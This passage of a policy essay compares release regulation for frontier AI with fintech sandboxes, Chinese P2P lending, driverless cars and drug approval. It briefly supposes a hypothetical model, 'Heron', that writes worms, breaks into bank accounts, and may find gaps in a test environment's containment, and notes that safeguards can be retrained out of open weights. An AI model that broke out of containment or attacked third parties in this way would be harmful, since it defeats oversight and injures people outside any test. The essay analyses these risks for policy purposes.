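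Gans uses a two-period example to show how much reversibility is worth. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. The system has a 35% chance of being harmful, and releasing it to everyone will show whether it is. The average loss in the first period is 0.4 (1 − 35% × 4 = −0.4). If the planner can withdraw the system, it will keep the system in the second period only if it proves harmless, which is worth about 0.59 on average (0.9 × 65%). This gain exceeds the loss, so the planner should release the system to everyone at once. If the planner can't withdraw the system, it should not release it at all. Even at a 20% chance of harm, when release would be worthwhile without any learning, an irreversible system should go to only part of the public at first.

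Gans assumes that harms show up only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that evidence arrives over time regardless of how many people use the technology, and that some users won't be able to switch back after a disaster. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harmed students. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly.

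Each assumption fits part of frontier AI. Aldgate can test in its own laboratory whether Heron can write a worm, so it doesn't need to release Heron early to find out. But laboratory tests can't show what millions of customers will ask Heron to do. The case for early release therefore depends on what Aldgate can learn only from use, and on its ability to withdraw Heron if the results are bad.

Publishing a model's weights removes that ability, because no order to Aldgate can affect the copies that people have downloaded, so *k* is effectively infinite. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's project would fail the regulator's test, because it loses 1 a year on average and nobody could stop it. Guerreiro and colleagues also conclude that irreversible releases should be allowed only if their expected benefits already exceed their expected harms. The customer-service agent that was worth keeping on sale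 at a belief of 29% would go on losing about $11 million in an average month if its weights were public.

A developer that gives its weights away collects very little of the benefit, and in that situation Henry and colleagues recommend lower approval standards and no liability. But their recommendation assumes that the regulator can still withdraw the product. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the regulator has to rely entirely on the approval standard.

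Making the reversible release first would preserve some of the learning. Aldgate could sell access to Heron on its own servers for a year and publish the weights only if the year went well. The trial would not reveal every danger, because people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which customers using Aldgate's servers may be unable to do. Outsiders would learn more by studying the published model, but the regulator could use their findings only in deciding about the next model.

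## Fintech: sandboxes with limits and Chinese lending platforms without them

Finance has the longest record of limited release. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applicants in 2016, and more than fifty countries have since set up their own. By 2016, China had spent almost a decade letting peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms, websites through which people lend money to strangers, open with hardly any checks.

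### How the British sandbox works

Before admitting a firm to its sandbox, the FCA asks whether the product is new, is meant for the UK financial market and would benefit consumers. It also asks whether the firm needs the sandbox and is ready to start, which generally means having a working version. It does not allow tests that involve taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running a trading venue. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff do a first check within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then aims to decide within another eight to twelve. The FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications up to the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report, and the acceptance rate in 2025 was 13%.

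Firms in the sandbox still need authorisation for any regulated activity, but they get a restricted version that covers only the agreed test. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* strictly limit the number of customers, while requiring enough to give statistically useful results, and treat three to six months as a suitable length for a test. Ordinary customers should not bear the risks of the test. They can complain to the firm and then to an ombudsman, and claim from a national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to accept less protection.

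A case officer works out further safeguards with each firm, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans. Another firm's automated advice software sent each customer a report immediately, but the firm told customers not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a human adviser had checked it. This let the firm test the software on real cases, and customers lost nothing from its mistakes as long as the adviser caught them.

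Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with little harm to customers. After the test, it reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions lifted. About a third of the firms that tested in the first group used what they learned to change their business model significantly before a wider launch.

The FCA can also waive a rule for a test or issue a letter promising no enforcement action. The sandbox is nearly the reverse of lenient entry with severe punishment, because it is hard to get into and the penalties are lighter. The FCA can be forgiving because it has already limited the harm a failed test can do.

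### What the outcome studies measured

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies firms that entered the FCA's sandbox between 2016 and 2019. Because the FCA admitted them in five groups, the paper could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry than those still waiting, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1%. A comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered found almost the same increase in capital. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the similar firms.

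Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry was not random, because the FCA chooses firms that look promising and these might have done better anyway. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate this selection from the effect of the test. Their sandbox firms did better than matched outsiders but no better after entry than before it, which suggests that the FCA was mostly picking good firms. Their samples were small (46 matched pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising), so they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money.

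These studies provide little evidence about harm to consumers, because they measure capital raised, company size and survival, and a firm could do well on all three while treating its customers badly. Cornelli and colleagues say that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of its own work, reports better outcomes for consumers but describes the evidence as early and limited. The sandbox may well have protected customers, since it capped their numbers and kept their right to compensation, but that is an inference from its design.

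### China's lending platforms

Chinese P2P platforms faced no such limits. Chen, Deakin and colleagues (2021), in *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?*, interviewed people in the industry and found that the government had left the platforms alone partly because it wanted more innovation and more lending to people whom banks turned away. Even in 2015 the regulator apparently did not know how the platforms operated.

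Peer-to-peer lending in China grew from $5.5 billion in 2013 to $328 billion in 2017, according to Huang's *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (2022). The number of platforms peaked at more than 3,600 in November 2015, by the industry count in Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2019). Huang puts the number of lenders and borrowers at over 4 million, but Caixin's *China's 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) gives 50 million investors at the peak.

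A P2P platform is supposed to introduce lenders to borrowers and leave lenders with the risk of default. Chinese platforms competed for lenders by promising to repay them if borrowers didn't. Huang argues that this promise had turned almost all of the platforms into unlicensed banks by 2016, with small reserves and little skill in managing risk. A few defaults could empty a platform's reserve fund, and frightened lenders would rush to withdraw their money.

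Some platforms were frauds. Ezubao opened in July 2014 and promised returns of 9% to 14.6% (Fortune, 2016). It was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. It collected 59.8 billion yuan (about $9 billion) from some 900,000 people, and when police made arrests in early 2016 it still owed them 38 billion. In 2017 a Beijing court sentenced its founder, Ding Ning, and his brother to life in prison, and 24 others to between three and fifteen years. The two companies behind it were fined 1.9 billion yuan, about 5% of the unpaid debt, according to Han's *Two Chinese executives get life in prison for $7.7 bln Ponzi scheme*.

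Regulators began issuing general rules for the sector in 2015 and tightened them over the next four years. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rules came too late to prevent the frauds, and may even have encouraged borrowers to default in the hope that their platform would close before it could sue them. By late November 2020 the government had closed every platform, including the honest ones. That August, Guo Shuqing, the head of China's banking regulator, had said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion). Six months after his statement, the police had recovered just over 80 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). Some of the debt came from ordinary bad loans, which no policing would have recovered.

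### What the sentences deterred

The threat of execution did not deter Ezubao's founders. Raising funds by fraud carried the death penalty in China until 1 November 2015, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese criminal law amendments to take effect November 1* (2015). By then, Ezubao had been running for more than a year. The year before Ezubao opened, China executed a businessman for a fundraising fraud of about $460 million, according to Rappler.

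Losses also continued after the 2017 Ezubao sentences. Huang lists 30 platforms that collapsed owing more than a billion yuan each, and 27 of them, with combined unpaid loans of about 142 billion yuan, fell after the verdict. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because many of those platforms were probably in trouble before the verdict, tighter rules and nervous lenders hastened the collapses, and nobody can count the people who decided not to start a fraud.

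A severe sentence also does little to stop a Ponzi scheme that is already running. The operator has committed the crime and will be exposed as soon as new money stops coming in, so the safest choices are to keep going or to run. Of the 6,292 platform collapses in Huang's data, 1,219 happened because the owners absconded, and another 397 led to investigations for possible fraud.

Discovery came late partly because investors in a growing Ponzi scheme get their money when they ask for it, so they don't complain. For most of the time it operated, Ezubao would have looked healthy on the measures in the British studies, because it was raising about 3.5 billion yuan in an average month and staying in business. Catching the fraud earlier would have required inspecting the accounts before investors had reason to complain, and few officials were available to do that. Asian Legal Business reports that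 Shanghai's local finance bureau had between 16 and 39 staff at the end of 2016 and that some districts had none. It also reports that one large platform in Hebei province said officials there had ignored 200 of its reports and requests.

One of Huang's recommendations, which would have depended less on inspectors, was to make platforms keep lenders' money in accounts at commercial banks and move it only through them. This would have made it much harder for an owner to disappear with the money. From 2014, Britain required platforms to protect clients' money, hold some capital and get authorisation. British platforms never guaranteed repayment, and the industry survived there. British rules might not have saved the Chinese platforms, though, because the two countries also differ in ways unrelated to regulation, such as China's lack of a universal credit-scoring system and its larger share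 of inexperienced investors.

### What would limit the harm in a test of an AI model

A cap on customers works in finance because the customers are usually the ones who lose money. If a firm may serve 1,000 people and hold £500 from each, it can lose at most £500,000 of their money, and the regulator can require capital or a refund guarantee to cover that.

The same cap on customers does less to limit the harm from a frontier model. The people whose bank accounts Heron broke into were not Aldgate's customers, and their number depended on how many accounts Heron could reach. The OpenAI breaches of 2026 happened during internal tests, which have no customers, so a cap would not have limited the damage.

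Restricting what the model can reach and do limits the harm. A regulator could forbid a live internet connection, restrict an agent to a few named accounts, cap the money it may spend, or require a person to approve each payment, much as the human adviser checked the automated financial advice. Customer caps remain useful for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical answers, but they may not contain a worm, which could spread from the first infected machine outside the test.

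These limits are also harder to trust. A regulator can check how many customers a fintech firm has whether or not its product works, but whether a test environment will hold a capable model is a technical question, and the model may be good at finding gaps. The regulator would need evidence that the containment works before the test begins, which is ex ante assurance of the test environment, though not of the model itself.

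The FCA's *Innovation Insights* shows the kind of AI that financial sandboxes handle well. In 2025, 31% of applications for the FCA's main support services involved AI, and firms tested products such as automated investment advice and credit assessment for small businesses. The possible losses from these products are mostly financial, and the FCA knows who would bear them.

### Sandboxes in AI law

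The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. Under Article 57, a developer and a national authority agree a plan for building and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. If the developer keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it pays no fines under the Act. It remains liable under ordinary law for damage to other people, and the authority can suspend the test if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. This arrangement is sensible for accidents because victims can still claim damages and the developer has less reason to hide problems from the regulator, although victims can recover only what the developer is able to pay.

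American programmes mainly offer companies relief from rules. Utah's 2024 law lets the state and a company sign an agreement that limits the number of users and sets safeguards. In return, the state can reduce fines or give the company time to fix a breach before fining it. Texas allows tests of up to 36 months under a law in force since January 2026, and its attorney general cannot prosecute a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's September 2025 bill, would let companies ask federal agencies to waive or modify their rules for renewable two-year periods.

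These arrangements suit a company that wants to use AI in a regulated business such as medicine or lending, where existing rules stand in its way, but they offer much less to a frontier developer. British fintech firms accept caps and supervision because most of them could not legally trade without authorisation, and the sandbox is an easier way to get it. Under California's SB 53, Aldgate can release Heron to everyone without asking permission, so it would gain almost nothing by volunteering for a trial with two hundred customers.

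## Self-driving cars: testing on public roads and punishment after crashes

Unlike a frontier AI developer, a company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California needs permits from two state agencies, and either agency can suspend its permit. At the federal level, American carmakers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and no agency approves driving software before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and press for a recall, which for software often means an update. People hurt in a crash can sue.

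NHTSA identifies possible safety problems mainly through crash reports, which it has required since June 2021 for cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2023, companies had to report a crash within one day of learning of it, report again on the tenth day, and send updates whenever they learned something material, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise. Each day of non-compliance was a separate violation. Companies had to report even some low-speed crashes that injured nobody badly, so NHTSA heard about some near misses. A few reports can be enough to start an inquiry. In October 2024, the agency began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

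### Permits in California and few questions in Arizona

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars. It can suspend them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and a suspension has no set length, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides who may carry passengers. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC (2023) allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge fares in San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

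Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. A 2015 order from its governor, Doug Ducey, set up an oversight committee, which met twice and decided that other states' laws mostly stifled innovation without adding much safety. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments collected any safety information from the companies. Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California's DMV revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a permit. California's decision kept the tests off its own roads, but they went ahead in a state that had less information about them.

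### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when a collision was imminent, and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

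The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash, and Ducey barred the company from testing in the state. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that this did not put the company's conduct beyond criticism. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In September 2020, they accused her of negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment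 and received three years of supervised probation (*Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, NHPR, 2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

The criminal penalty therefore gave companies little reason to change. Uber's choices had removed the backups, but the only person who could go to prison was an employee who had no say in them. The investigation did more to change how Uber ran its tests. Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available again during tests, and the NTSB concluded that this reduced the risk. But federal law bars plaintiffs from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages, so the best account of what went wrong could not help a court decide how much Uber should pay.

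The NTSB asked the federal government to review automated test vehicles before they use public roads, according to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). NHTSA required crash reports instead.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the CPUC's decision on fares, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

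The day after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day. The ten-day report omitted it too. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

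The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that Cruise also showed DMV officials footage that ended at the car's first stop, and that they learned what happened next from another government agency. They asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, on the grounds that the cars might respond dangerously when a person was hurt and that Cruise's silence had made it harder to judge their safety. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while it waited. The company could still test with a safety driver.

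The fines took much longer. In June 2024, the CPUC imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision, with regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme.

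On 10 December 2024, General Motors (GM), which owned about 90% of Cruise, announced it would stop funding the robotaxi service. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

### The fines and the permit

The three fines came to $2.1 million. All were for what Cruise left out of its accounts of the crash, and no agency fined it for the dragging itself. By GM's figures, Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or about the total of its fines every seven hours. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) puts the injured woman's settlement at between $8 million and $12 million, about four to six times the fines.

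Losing the permit cost far more than the fines. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), and had planned for $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2025. After the crash, Cruise stopped operating nationwide, lost its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM (2025) recorded restructuring charges for Cruise of $478 million in 2023 and $1.1 billion in 2024, together about 750 times the fines.

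The suspension did not cause all of the charges. Cruise was losing billions before the crash and had a strong competitor in Waymo. The charges also covered the indefinite delay of a purpose-built vehicle, and GM expected the closure to save more than $1 billion a year. Even if the suspension accounted for only a tenth of the charges, it cost GM 75 times as much as the fines.

A suspension has other advantages over a fine. Its cost to the company grows with the value of the business, while the CPUC's fine was capped at $7,500 a day. The DMV needed only to find an unreasonable risk, not prove how much harm the crash had caused, and Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the fault. In Henry and colleagues' model, the DMV was enforcing the withdrawal standard *z*, which it could do because Cruise needed a permit in the first place.

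Arizona stopped Uber's tests without a permit system, but only because its governor intervened after a death. A permit makes a suspension more predictable, because the grounds for it and the conditions for lifting it are in writing. California's permits didn't prevent the Cruise crash, however, and the CPUC had expanded the company's permission that summer against the city's advice. A penalty as severe as suspension may also tempt a company to hide a crash.

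### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot needs no driverless permit because it assists a human driver, who must keep watching the road. People hurt in crashes rely mainly on the courts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

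In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

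Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and other groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury blamed the driver most and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), the attorneys general of the three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they argue is Florida's legal limit. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The same article reports that a Florida bill to limit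 the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, Tesla's total bill of $242.6 million, which is 5.7 times the compensation, would be right if Tesla expected to pay for only about 18% of the harm for which it was responsible. That percentage could be realistic, because a crash involving driver assistance always has a human driver to blame, and victims may find it hard to show what the software did. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs in this case had hired an expert to recover data from the car after Tesla said it could not find the data. The award may not influence Tesla, since it comes to about 0.25% of the company's 2024 revenue and may still be reduced.

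### What the mileage can show

Crashes are common enough that a regulator can compare the safety of driverless cars and human drivers without waiting for a disaster. Waymo has by far the longest record in the United States. In 2025, a Waymo research team published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. In Waymo's own later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse was about 90%.

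In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re instead counted liability claims, which largely leave out crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, against 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 88% fewer claims for property damage. Most of the advantage remained when they compared Waymo only with human drivers in recent car models, so it is not mainly due to newer cars having better brakes.

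Waymo's staff worked on both studies, but outsiders can check much of the first because it uses crash reports that NHTSA collects and publishes. A reduction this large in injury crashes would be hard to produce by choosing a favourable comparison group. The evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on the kinds of city street where they drove.

Waymo's record can't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles. By the usual formula for bounding rare failures, a fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars, and an average can hide an unusual fault. Cruise's cars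 could have had an excellent injury rate and still have dragged anyone who ended up underneath them, and that problem was exposed only by an accident that nobody had planned for.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed its crash reporting rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and carmakers no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes if the only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. This reduces paperwork, but the agency will learn of the most serious crashes later and see fewer of the minor ones that might point to a common fault. By contrast, the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that House Republicans drafted in early 2026, would add a requirement that makers prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that their system is safe.

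California has been adding sanctions short of suspension. Police there could not ticket a driverless car for a traffic offence because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, a state law has let them issue the company a notice of non-compliance, which the DMV also sees. In April 2025, the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating conditions without suspending its permit. A regulator that can only choose between a warning and a shutdown may wait too long to act on a moderate problem, and these powers would make it easier to step in early.

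China tightened its rules within weeks of a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the crash. In April, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop testing unfinished features on ordinary customers, and to get approval before sending significant driving-software updates to cars already on the road. The approval requirement replaced lenient entry with a check before release, at least for updates. The ministry continued to admit more advanced systems one at a time, and in December 2025 it approved the first two car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions.

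The United Kingdom chose from the start to combine approval beforehand with penalties afterwards. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on public roads only after the government has authorised it as at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the regulator can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. Official inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame.

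Several of its rules address problems in the American cases. A person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself, though this would not have protected Vasquez, who was supervising an unfinished system. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and senior managers can face charges for it, so a company in Cruise's position would have more to lose. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so a family like Benavides's should not have to wait for a dispute with the manufacturer to end. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

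### Why the regime suits car crashes

Lenient entry has worked better for self-driving cars than it did for Chinese lending platforms, even though fines were small and court cases took years. One reason is that crashes that injure people are hard to miss, because police and ambulances come to the scene. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, but the DMV learned of it within days because other people had seen the footage. Investors in Ezubao, by contrast, had no reason to complain until their money was gone.

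After a crash, it is usually clear whose car was involved. Herzberg's family did not have to work out which company's software had failed, and the parties in the Benavides case disputed the share of blame but not the car's make. A company is therefore likely to be punished for a serious crash by its driverless car, so the penalty does not have to be many times the harm to deter. Blame is harder to assign in crashes involving driver assistance, because a court must separate the software's part from the driver's.

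The harm is also local. The worst of the three crashes killed one person and injured another, and a company the size of Uber, GM or Tesla can pay for that in full. A bad software update could cause many crashes in a day, but regulators can ground a fleet that needs a permit, and a company can send its cars a fix. Minor crashes happen often enough to reveal a fault before it has killed many people, if companies report them. Waymo's record shows the benefit of allowing cars onto public roads, since no laboratory test could have established how its cars compare with human drivers over 127 million miles.

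An escaped computer worm has few of these properties. It may cross borders within hours, its victims may not know where it came from, and there may be no earlier, smaller failures to learn from. The permit is the part of the American arrangement that would transfer most easily to frontier AI, because the DMV used it to stop Cruise's driverless cars within weeks, long before anyone had settled how much to fine the company.

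## Medicines: approval before sale and slow detection afterwards

American drug law began with lenient entry. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that selling a poisonous medicine was bad for business but legal.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections that people had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few simple animal tests would have shown it was lethal. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

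The first shipments left in early September, and reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths.

The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label was false. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it. The company paid a fine of $16,800, about $160 for each death, and more than $150,000 to victims' families, according to WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

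According to the FDA's own history, a stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths pushed it through, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time.

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, tested the new law. The company that wanted to sell it in the United States repeatedly submitted what it considered proof of safety, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The FDA estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with deformities in the 46 countries that had approved it. Kelsey held the drug back because the evidence was poor, not because she had predicted the birth defects. A regulator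 can block a drug for lack of evidence only when the company has to prove it is safe.

The 1938 law still did little to control the testing of new drugs. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. Congress changed this in October 1962, again by passing a bill that was already pending. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to prove that a drug worked, not only that it was safe. The FDA also gained control over clinical trials, and companies had to report side effects after approval.

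### What a trial can find

New medicines now usually go through three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they test it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they typically assign 300 to 3,000 patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Most pivotal trials, on which approval mainly depends, have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

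Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people taking it has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30,000 people. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will die.

Trials also miss small increases in common illnesses, and these increases can do much more damage. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 7,700 people on the drug and as many on a placebo. If 20 million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 100,000 extra heart attacks.

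### The cost of waiting

Longer trials would find more of these harms, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work, and companies would develop fewer of them. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. About 42 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for the fall and found little sign that it had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

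Critics doubted that the law had caused the whole fall. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where controls were lighter, and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but more so in the United States. This suggests the law caused part of the decline. The fall in new drugs also probably overstates the harm to patients, because some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The 1962 law made the FDA review medicines it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective.

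Delay still harms patients, and this harm is easy to overlook. Families of the children who took the elixir could write to the president, but people who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them. Patients with AIDS did know that experimental treatments existed, and in the late 1980s they campaigned for faster access.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA responded in 1992 with accelerated approval, a form of lenient entry for drugs that treat serious diseases. The agency accepts early signs that a drug works, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. In terms of Henry and colleagues' model, the FDA lowers the approval standard *S* and relies on the withdrawal standard *z*.

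Most of the record concerns cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years, so a typical withdrawn use stayed approved for almost four years without proof that it helped patients.

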